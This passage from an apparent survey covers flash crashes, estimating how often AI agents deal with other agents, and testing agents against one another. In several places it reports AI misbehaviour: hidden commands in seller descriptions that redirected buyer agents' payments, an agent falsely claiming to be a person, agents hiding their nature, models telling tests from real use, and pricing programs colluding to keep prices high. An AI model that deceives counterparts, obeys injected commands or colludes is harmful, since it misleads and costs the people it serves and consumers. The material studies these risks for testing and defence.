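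BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a study by a committee of central banks, attributes the pound's fall to several factors, above all the time of day and mechanical selling. At that hour, few dealers with authority to take large risks were at their desks. As the price fell, banks that had sold options had to sell pounds to limit their risk. Stop-loss orders added to the selling, according to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017).

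An automatic pause in sterling futures trading, intended as a safeguard, may also have contributed. Some dealers used the futures price to guide what they offered in the main currency market, and they may have offered less without that price. Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much weight this explanation deserves. In 2010, by contrast, a five-second pause came just before the recovery.

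*New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate. Dealers normally traded about £32 million of these a second, but only £0.2 million during the crash. The gap between buying and selling prices, a measure of trading costs, rose to 60 times its normal level. Dealers could then offset only 31% of their trades with clients, which left them with more risk and made it harder to trade in the main currency market as well. The FCA estimates that this feedback made conditions in the main market 12% worse. The effect is modest, which suggests that most of the damage arose within the main market.

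### Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025

News played a part in the crypto crash of 10 October 2025. The prices of most cryptocurrencies fell sharply after President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. Within about a day, exchanges had forcibly closed some $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

A crypto exchange holds collateral from each trader who borrows. When losses have used up most of it, the exchange's program closes the position, usually by selling. This can set off a chain of forced sales like the one among the hedge funds in 2007, except that no lender or manager has a chance to negotiate. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions when the losers' collateral could not cover what they owed. A trader who held one position to offset the risk of another could then lose that protection.

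In this event the feedback came partly from the exchanges. Their liquidation programs would have reacted to one another's sales even if no trader had used a program. A test of agents for a marketplace therefore needs to include the marketplace's own automatic rules.

### Whether fast traders calm or worsen extreme moves

The final paper by Kirilenko and colleagues compares the change in each group's holdings each second with price changes in that second and the previous 20. In the three days before the 2010 crash, market makers tended to buy while the price was falling and sell while it was rising, which steadies a market. High-frequency traders did the opposite over the same very short periods. They were also good at trading against the last orders at a price before it changed. They made 34% of the purchases that traded immediately against standing offers, but 58% of the last hundred before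 the price rose.

In a statistical test, the market makers' trading pattern changed during the fall on 6 May, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not. The test covers only about 800 seconds, so it could have missed a moderate change. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their response to the selling. The two findings are compatible, because a program that always sells its holdings quickly does little harm when there are plenty of other buyers, but can deepen a fall when they have gone, without its owner seeing anything unusual in how it behaves.

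Studies of larger numbers of events have mixed results. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency traders on the Nasdaq exchange usually traded against extreme moves in a single share, buying as the price fell and selling as it rose. But when several shares made extreme moves at the same time, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the moves.

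Aquilina, Ysusi and colleagues, who studied British shares for the FCA, found more harm. As a price began to move sharply, several kinds of participant shifted their standing orders to less favourable prices, which made the move larger. High-frequency traders did this most and were usually slower than some other firms to return to normal. The study left out moves severe enough to trigger a trading halt on the London Stock Exchange, so it may not describe the worst cases.

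In the sterling crash, high-frequency traders, hedge funds and asset managers stepped in while dealers withdrew. The share of derivatives trading by firms other than dealers rose from 35% to 98%, but the market had almost stopped, and the FCA notes that these firms traded too little to halt the fall.

Limits on what these firms will hold could explain much of the difference. A firm that trades a thousand stocks can absorb a sudden sale of one of them at little risk. If all thousand fall together, it reaches its limits on all of them at once and has to stop buying or start selling. Fast traders would then calm small, common disturbances but not large, rare ones. That would fit the currency market of 2006 and 2007, where more automated trading did not raise volatility on average. If so, a good record in many small incidents gives people supervising agents only weak evidence of how the agents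 would behave in a large one.

### AI agents in markets so far

No published investigation appears to have shown that agents built on large language models caused or worsened a flash crash. In 2026 officials still described this as a possibility. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary, according to *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026). Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund similarly warned about herding in July, according to the German article *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and a loss of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns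 AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The older events did not clearly involve this danger. Waddell & Reed's program had no model of how others would respond to its sales, but an agent that can plan might learn that a small trade produces a large response, and then make such trades on purpose. It is still unknown whether any agents have done this with real money.

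### Signs before and during the crashes

Some signs appeared in time for someone to act on them, and others only once the price was already moving.

| Event | Before the main move | During it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share futures, 2010 | High volatility, fewer buy orders, prices that differed between venues | Heavy trading by fast traders whose holdings barely changed; almost no buy orders |
| Treasury bonds, 2014 | A sharp fall in standing orders over the preceding hour; slower exchange computers | Record volume, more self-trading, smaller quantities on offer |
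| Sterling, 2016 | A quiet time of day; an imbalance of orders only seconds ahead | Large gaps between the prices of successive trades; dealers almost absent |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Large positions held with borrowed money | Forced sales that increased as prices fell |

The amount of warning varied greatly. In the bond market, the quantity on offer had been falling for an hour before the crash. In sterling, it still looked healthy a minute before, so a supervisor would have had to rely on the time of day and on knowing which participants would be forced to sell. Volume was high in the bond and futures markets when it was hardest to trade a large amount, so high volume was a misleading sign of health. Comparing volume with the change in participants' holdings would have been more useful, but this requires records that identify each account, which ordinary traders don't have.

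Investigators chose these events because prices crashed, so the table doesn't show how often the same signs appear without a crash. Self-trading and one-sided order flow both occur on ordinary days. A supervisor also has to measure a sign over a long quiet period to find out how many false alarms it would give.

In the retail electricity market, the number of households that switch supplier corresponds to trading volume, and the number of extra households each supplier could take on without raising its tariff corresponds to standing buy orders. Suppose the cheapest supplier has bought enough electricity for 50,000 more homes, and agents switch 450,000 homes to it. A count of switches would show an unusually active market. The operator would foresee the shortfall only if it had asked suppliers how many more customers they could serve at the advertised price.

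## Measuring how many of an agent's counterparts are agents

The currency platform EBS labelled every order as a person's or a program's, but most platforms where AI agents interact don't record this. Marketplace operators and companies that deploy agents therefore have to estimate the agent-to-agent share, the fraction of interactions in which both sides are agents. To do this, they choose what to count, classify each counterpart, correct for classification errors, and repeat the measurement to track changes in the share.

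### Requests, deals and money

Agents can make up most of the counterparts in a market long before they act for most of its participants. In the electricity market with one million households, suppose agents choose the supplier for 10% of households and request quotes 20 times a year for each, while people in the other households request quotes once a year. Agents then make 2 million requests and people make 900,000, so agents make 69% of the total. If three of the four suppliers quote through agents, and all four receive the same mix of requests, 52% of interactions have agents on both sides.

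In general, if agents act for a fraction *p* of participants and each makes *k* times as many requests as a person, their share of requests is

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*),

which passes one half when *p* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With a *k* of 20, that happens when just under 5% of households use agents. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has imagined a person who checks five retailers for a camera and an agent that checks 5,000 sites, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). Agents would then make half of all visits once one shopper in a thousand used them. Prince's numbers are only an illustration, but a deployer can estimate *k* from its own logs.

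The answer depends on the unit being counted. The table assumes that households with agents switch supplier once a year and the rest once every five years. It also assumes that households with agents spend twice as much on electricity as those without, since people with high bills have the most to gain from an agent.

| What the operator counts | Buyer uses an agent (10% of households) | Both sides use agents (10%) | Buyer uses an agent (60% of households) | Both sides use agents (60%) |
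| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Households | 10% | 7.5% | 60% | 45% |
| Switches | 36% | 27% | 88% | 66% |
| Value of the contracts switched | 53% | 39% | 94% | 70% |
| Requests for quotes | 69% | 52% | 97% | 73% |

A supplier that wants to test its sales agent should count requests, or preferably conversations, because the agent will have to handle them. One conversation can contain dozens of requests, so counting requests gives extra weight to long or clumsy exchanges. An operator worried about customers leaving all at once should count households and their spending. Agents' share of requests is already 69% when they act for a tenth of households, and it can't rise much further, so it would barely reflect a sixfold increase in the number of customers who might leave together.

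The share also depends on whose counterparts are counted. When agents act for 10% of households, a supplier's sales agent deals with another agent in 69% of its requests, and a household's agent does so in 75%. Across the whole market, 52% of requests have agents on both sides, but only if agents and people contact the same suppliers. If agents avoid the one supplier that answers by hand, perhaps because it is slow, the market share rises to 69%. If all of that supplier's requests come from agents, it falls to 44%. An operator should therefore record both sides of each interaction instead of multiplying two averages.

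### Telling agents from people

The easiest evidence to collect is the user-agent string, a short text normally included in each web request that names the program sending it. Any program can send a false one. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, found in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that many requests in the name of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 414,210 visits to one marketplace in which attackers posing as an AI agent tried stolen passwords. It also describes the opposite error, in which a real agent passed for an ordinary desktop browser.

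A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Cloudflare gives the label "signed agent" to agents that generally take instructions from an individual user, follow its policy and run on a platform that signs their requests, and it checks each signature. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare's earlier scheme vetted helpful bots, such as those that index websites, but that bots now take direction from users as well as from their owners. Counting signatures produces few false alarms but misses most agents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026, so a count of verified agents would have included only about one in 43 of those sessions.

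Behavioural detection looks for signs of automation in a visitor's actions, such as the timing of clicks or the order of pages. Cloudflare's tool Precursor watches a whole session instead of relying on a single check, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Behavioural detection can find agents that don't identify themselves, but it can also flag people with unusual habits. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7–15% of real traffic. Behavioural detection also often misses agents that imitate human browsing.

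Some sessions involve both a person and an agent. In an agentic browser, which is a web browser with a built-in agent, the owner can log in and then hand over to the agent. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) shows signs of this. Between July and August, account pages rose from 6.4% to 7.1% of agent activity, while login pages fell from 7% to 5.5%. For a session like this, the electricity supplier should record whether the person or the agent chose the tariff, regardless of which one typed the password.

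Asking a counterpart in conversation whether it is an agent takes almost no effort, but an agent may have instructions to conceal that it is one. It is safer to ask after the deal has closed, because some agents treat a counterpart differently when they believe it is human. A marketplace operator can also require truthful answers as a condition of access and telephone a random sample of households to check them. Asking may be enough on the supply side, since the operator has only four suppliers and can inspect their systems.

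These methods work best together. Signatures identify some agents with near certainty, behavioural detection classifies the remaining counterparts, and the checked sample shows how often that classification is wrong.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector catches 80% of agents, mislabels 5% of people as agents, and flags 35% of a supplier's counterparts. If the true share of agents is *t*, the flagged share is

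*f* = 0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*),

so

*t* = (*f* − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40.

In a group of 1,000 counterparts, the detector correctly flags 320 of the 400 agents and wrongly flags 30 of the 600 people, for a total of 350 flags. Correcting this total for the detector's error rates gives an estimate of the number of agents. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

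The deployer has to measure the two error rates on visitors it knows to be agents or people. It can send popular agents through its own website and telephone some of its customers. With 200 known agents and 200 known people, chance alone leaves a margin of about four percentage points either side of the 40% estimate. A larger sample would narrow this margin but would not help if the test cases were unlike the real visitors. If the detector catches only 60% of agents among real visitors, and still flags 35% of all visitors, about 55% are agents. If it instead mislabels 15% of people, the true share is about 31%.

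The correction becomes unreliable when agents are rare. If only 0.2% of visitors were agents, the same detector would flag about 5.2% of visitors, and 97% of those it flagged would be people. If the detector actually mislabelled 4% of people but the deployer assumed 5%, the formula would give a negative share. To measure a share of 0.2%, a detector must mislabel far fewer than one person in 500.

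### What the traffic figures count

In June 2026 Cloudflare reported that bots were making about 57% of requests for web pages. A bot is any program that sends requests automatically. Many are crawlers, which copy pages to build a search index or train a model. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for AI training. AI bots of all kinds averaged only 4.2% of page requests in Cloudflare's figures for 2025, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*.

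News reports often failed to distinguish agents from other bots. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the whole majority to agents, and even Weiss and colleagues introduced the figure as a milestone for "agent traffic". There is also no standard way to count bots. Osmonbekov notes that Thales, a French technology group, says bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2023.

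A request from a real agent is not an agent-to-agent interaction if an ordinary web server answers it, because the server just sends the page and has no goal of its own. A single question can also produce many requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, IBM researcher Sandi Besen gives the example of a research agent that runs about 20 searches to answer one query. Twenty page requests may therefore come from one person's question and involve no negotiation between agents.

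HUMAN Security's annual report separates agents from other AI traffic. In December 2025, training crawlers made up 74% of AI traffic. Scrapers, which supply AI products with current information such as prices, made up 24%, and agents made up 1.7%. Agent traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold, but from what HUMAN Security calls a very low base. Agents' share of all traffic was smaller still, because the 1.7% is a share of AI traffic only.

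*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate. Among 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, 44% were bots and 0.2% were AI assistants using a real web browser on a person's behalf. Excluding the bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. The count leaves out assistants that fetch a page without opening a browser. Packer's detection service is new and has a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots, so the sample may not be typical. But Packer sells agent detection and would have little reason to understate the number of agents.

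A study by Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, also found little agent traffic, with 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites. Packer calculates that this is about 23 per site, or less than one a day. Each site's total number of visits is unknown, so this is only a rough check on the 0.2%.

The agent-to-agent share can't exceed the agents' share on either side. On sites like those in Packer's sample, fewer than one visit in 100 could be agent-to-agent, even if every site replied through an agent. The limit would differ for shares of deals or money, and for individual sites. One customer of the security company DataDome found that 9.75% of its traffic over 30 days was agentic, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind*, though DataDome's definition also includes crawlers. This broad definition also helps explain DataDome's much larger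 totals, such as the nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter of 2026 reported in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Agents are more common where a service lets software connect directly. According to Osmonbekov, the payments company Stripe reported that agents sent 70% of the commands that fetch data through its programming interface. An electricity supplier that offers quotes both on a website and through such an interface should therefore measure each separately.

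Estimates of how often agents reach a checkout depend heavily on the unit counted. In the Clarity study, 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout, while HUMAN Security found that only 2.1% of agent activity in August was on checkout and payment pages. Both could be right if a typical session covered about a dozen pages and one session in four included a single checkout page. Arkose counted companies instead, and found that more than 65% of its customers had met agents at logins, registrations or checkouts. That share would include customers that had met only a few agents.

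Companies rarely connect agents on purpose, but Reid and colleagues point out that two employees' agents can interact through a shared calendar, document or piece of software. A count of requests misses these interactions. Other exchanges inflate the count, such as when a coding agent hands parts of a task to copies of itself. These copies work for one principal, so a deployer should report their exchanges separately from those with outsiders.

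### Counting the people behind the agents

Every conversation on Moltbook, the social network for agents, might look like an interaction between agents. The network had more than 1.5 million agents, nearly 90 for each identifiable human principal, so counting agents alone would greatly overstate how many separate interests were present.

The average can also hide a few owners who run very many agents. If one person ran 500,000 of the 1.5 million agents and agents met at random, that person's agents would be on both sides of one conversation in nine.

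In the electricity market, a supplier could run thousands of agents that pose as households to learn its rivals' prices. The rivals would see strong demand and might buy electricity for customers who don't exist. To prevent this, the operator could require each quote request to include the household's meter number, then count meters as well as agents. It should also report the largest principal's share of requests.

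The opposite error occurs when one platform serves many people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a website can often detect only the intermediary, not the users behind it. A signature can confirm which platform sent a request, but not whether the platform acted for one household or 50,000. Meter numbers would settle this too, but they are personal data that the operator would need to protect.

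### Following the share over time

HUMAN Security recorded a 14.8% rise in agent traffic in June 2026, a fall in July and a 27% rise in August. If agent traffic kept growing at August's monthly rate for a year and other traffic stayed the same, a share of 0.2% would reach about 3.5%. That projection is very uncertain, because July's fall shows that one month's growth doesn't reliably predict the next month's.

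The mix of agents can change even faster. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, produced 40.7% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed in August but 3.6% in October, when Meta's agent Muse produced 59%. A detector that recognised most agent traffic in August might have missed much of it in October.

A detector that starts to miss more agents can hide growth in their share. If the electricity supplier's detector flags 35% of counterparts in both August and October, but the proportion of agents it catches falls from 80% to 60%, the true share has risen from 40% to about 55%. The supplier should therefore repeat its tests on known agents whenever the mix changes, and publish the flagged share and the error rates beside the corrected figure. When it replaces the detector, it should run the old and new versions together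 for a few weeks to find out how much of any jump comes from the new detector.

The supplier also needs to know which agents it is meeting so that it can test its own against them. If its visitors had resembled HUMAN Security's sample, a sales agent tested only against Comet in August would have received 96% of its agent traffic from agents other than Comet by October.

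## Testing an agent against other agents before deployment

A company that knows which agents its own agent will meet can test it against them before release. The company still needs tests with people, but a good score on those tests is weak evidence of how the agent will do with other agents.

### Why a good score with people does not carry over

Suppose an electricity supplier's sales agent offers a contract that earns the supplier $100, and takes $60 off for any customer who objects to the price twice. In a test with people, 10% object twice, so the average profit is 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $94. After release, the customers are household agents. Objecting takes them no effort and half of them do it twice, so the average falls to $70. Their developers then notice that a second objection always works and program every agent to make one, which brings the average down to $40.

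Trivedi and colleagues use the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded to it. In this example the gap is $54, but only the last $30 comes from responses to the sales agent's own rule. The other $24 arises because agents object more often than people do.

Adding more test customers, or more varied ones, does not show how an agent will perform when its counterparts adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a distribution of interactions and a rule for scoring the agent's behaviour. The evaluation is static if the distribution stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. In a dynamic evaluation, the counterparts adapt to the policy, which changes the distribution. The tester then has to decide how the counterparts learn, how far they reason about the agent's reasoning,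 and which stable outcome the score should measure. Trivedi and colleagues think no existing method meets all their requirements. Many tests include counterparts, but these usually follow scripts, so the results may differ from those with adaptive counterparts.

A supplier can partly simulate how other agents will adapt to its agent by testing in rounds. After each round, it gives the household agents the transcripts and lets them revise their tactics. In the example, the average profit would be $70, then $40, then $40 again. If the average profit is still falling in the last round, the supplier does not yet know how its agent will perform in use.

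Many companies save money by replacing human testers with simulated users, which are language models playing customers, but these are poor substitutes for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than people doing the same tasks, and that they were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a similar comparison on retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Automatic grading can add further errors, because a grader may reject a solution that a real customer would accept (*Mind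 the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026).

Simulated users are no better as substitutes for the agents a company will meet, because their developers built them to imitate ordinary customers, not to get the best deal. The agent under test may also recognise that they are simulated. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes a test in which models tried to tell real users' messages from imitations. More capable models did better, and their ability to detect imitations was improving faster than their ability to write convincing ones. The report also says that Mythos Preview sometimes gave curt or dismissive orders to its subagents, the agents it hands parts of a task to. That may just be an efficient way to give instructions, but it is a reason to examine how a model treats other agents separately from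 how it treats people.

### Choosing counterparts and running cross-play

An agent can be tested against copies of itself (self-play) or against agents that other people have built (cross-play). The electricity supplier needs both, since some households will use the same underlying model as its sales agent and others won't. The supplier should also test its agent against a weaker model, a stronger one, and a hostile agent instructed to get the lowest price by any means, including false claims and hidden commands. The baseline for these tests is the agent's conversations with real people.

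This table gives invented results for two versions of the sales agent, as average profit per conversation.

| Counterpart | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (baseline) | $10 | $9 |
| Copies of the same model | $10 | $9 |
| Another developer's model | $6 | $9 |
| A weaker model | $12 | $11 |
| A stronger model | $4 | $7 |
| A hostile agent | −$20 | −$1 |

A supplier that tested only with people and with copies would choose version A. But if the four ordinary kinds of agent are equally common, A earns an average of $8 from agents and B earns $9, so B is the better choice once more than half of conversations are with agents. Agents made 69% of requests when they acted for a tenth of households. If they had the same share of conversations, A would earn $8.62 and B $9.00.

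The supplier should consider the hostile row separately instead of averaging it with the others, because hostile agents will return as often as it is profitable. A loss of $20 per conversation is a reason to fix version A before release, even if such agents are rare at first. The supplier should also examine the extra $2 that A earns from weaker models, because it comes from households whose agents bargain badly, and a regulator might object to it.

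Measuring small differences requires many conversations. If the profit from a single conversation has a standard deviation of $10, the supplier needs about 770 conversations in each cell to measure the difference between two cells to within $1. Filling the table would take more than 9,000 conversations, about 1,500 of them with people.

When agents can act as buyer or seller, the number of pairings to test grows with the square of the number of models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) set every model against every other in both roles. Testing every pairing can show, for example, which models lead their opponents to accept deals that leave those opponents worse off than no deal. Agents made binding offers separately from their chat messages, so the researchers could calculate each side's gain without interpreting the conversation.

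*Cattle Trade* (2026), a test based on a game of bluffing and bargaining, used fewer combinations. It put six models into 15 groups of four, so that every pair met at least twice in 60 tournaments. In another 168 games, one model faced three simple scripted programs. These programs can't adapt, but because they never change, a tester can use them to compare agents released months apart.

Contests often reduce cross-play to a single rating. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest with a cross-play phase, in which agents with partly conflicting goals met one another. On the Elo scale, which chess also uses, the winner scored 1,546 and the third-placed agent 1,524. That gap implies the winner would do better in only about 53% of their meetings. A single rating also doesn't show which opponents an agent does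 badly against, which is what a deployer most needs to know.

### Long conversations

Language models can behave normally for a few turns and then drift. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, mainly among seven models. In each debate, one agent supported a statement and the other opposed it. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into 384 numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and compared how the debates ended.

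When a model debated a copy of itself, its conversations ended in a characteristic region whatever the topic, a pattern called an attractor state. When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart.

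Ko and Geiping also measured which model moved more. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the self-play endings of models A and B, and *m*<sub>A</sub> the point where A ends up when it talks to B. The pull on A is

α = (*m*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) · (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) / ‖*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>‖².

The value is 0 if A has not moved towards B's usual ending and 1 if it has moved the whole way. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. Models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the partner's usual ending, so a tester can't predict a mixed conversation from two self-play tests, though some of this movement may be ordinary variation between conversations.

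The partners of Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation itself, and the partners of several other models became more flattering. For an agent that bargains, changes of position matter more than these. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whichever side they had to argue, and GPT models sometimes came to favour the side they were supposed to oppose, while Grok kept its position. A sales agent that gradually abandoned its principal's position would cost its principal money, although these models were debating with nothing at stake, which may exaggerate the danger.

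The drift is stronger when the agents have no task. For the system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between each model and a copy of itself, with an instruction to act freely. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in long sequences of celebratory phrases and symbols, a pattern known as "spiritual bliss". Later models stopped doing this but developed other endings. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations in exchanges of single emoji, and Claude Mythos Preview ended 55% in a coherent but circular discussion about being unable to end the conversation. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a similar test with five opening prompts, in which one conversation turned into a farewell ceremony that never stopped.

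A new model can have a different attractor state from the one before it, so a deployer should repeat the test after every change of model. A price negotiation gives agents a clearer reason to stop than an open conversation, but the supplier should still let some test conversations continue after the deal. It can then check whether the sales agent ends the conversation, keeps to the agreed price and stays on the subject of electricity.

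### Bargaining for real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual because the agents traded real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated for them in four parallel markets, with no human intervention. In two markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

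In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 for the same bicycle when Opus was.

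If the two effects simply add up, they give the following price differences from a deal in which Haiku represents both sides.

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku sells | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus sells | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

Self-play would have hidden almost all of the difference. Prices are only 23 cents higher when Opus bargains with Opus than when Haiku bargains with Haiku, because the seller's skill and the buyer's skill offset each other. Prices differ by more than $5 between the two mixed pairings, Opus selling to Haiku and Haiku selling to Opus.

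The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, but at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result. The ratings suggest that a deployer can't rely on customer satisfaction to find out whether its agent is getting worse deals, so it has to compare prices for the same item.

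Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on how often items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A supplier that finds its agent losing to stronger ones may therefore need a better model, not just firmer instructions. However, the market was small and friendly, and all the models came from one developer.

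One agent also spoke as if it were a person. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its principal's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person on the internet. The false claim did no harm here, but a household agent that made up a house move could cause a supplier to close an account. Testers should check the factual claims in a sample of transcripts, including those of successful deals.

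The experiment shows how much the choice of agent matters. It does not show how agents compare with people, because Anthropic did not run a market in which the employees bargained for themselves.

### Choosing among sellers

A household agent that compares suppliers also has to decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies such choices in a simulated market. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask questions, receive offers and pay, while other agents answer for the businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. If the business meets every requirement, the customer gains the value of the order minus its price. Otherwise, the customer loses the price paid.

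With a perfect search tool, the best models came close to the greatest possible total gain for customers. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more than it should have. Customers' agents chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the strongest models.

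If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first. The supplier or the household agent's developer should therefore make the later offers better, by 1%, then 5%, then 10%, to find out how much better they must be before the agent waits for them. In the electricity market, an agent that ignores a 10% saving because it arrives two seconds later would reward suppliers for fast answers instead of low tariffs. The developer could tell the agent to wait for all four suppliers' offers and then repeat the test. It is unclear how much worse the agents are than people, who also often settle for the first acceptable offer, because the experiment had no human customers.

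Giving the agents more choice often made their decisions worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. A household agent that works well with four suppliers could therefore do badly in a market with 40.

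Bansal and colleagues also tested hostile sellers, whose descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors or hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden commands often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how well it resists manipulation, so each agent needs its own test with hostile counterparts.

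The agents in this market did not learn from one round to the next. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding such learning, which would bring the market closer to the dynamic evaluation that Trivedi and colleagues call for.

### How pricing agents come to hold prices high

Agents that set prices repeatedly can settle on prices above the competitive level, even though nobody has told them to and they can't communicate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. In the best-known experiment, Calvano and co-authors (2020) simulated a market with two firms. Each unit costs a firm 1 to produce. Customers prefer the lower price, but some stay with the more expensive firm. The competitive price, at which each firm is choosing the best reply to the other's price, is about 1.47. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.93.

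The demand formula in the experiment gives these profits per period:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Firm 1 gains 0.07 by undercutting a rival that charges 1.93. If both firms then charge the competitive price for one period, Firm 1 loses 0.11. A firm that expected this response would therefore do better to keep its price unchanged.

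Each firm in the experiment used Q-learning. Its program kept a table with an estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every price *a* it could charge in every situation *s*, where the situation was the pair of prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations. After each period the program updated one entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← 0.85 *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.15 [profit + 0.95 max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

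where *s*′ is the new situation and 0.95 is the weight on future profit. The programs tried many random prices at first and gradually stopped experimenting. By then they were charging well above 1.47. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high level. Calvano and co-authors interpreted this as punishment for undercutting.

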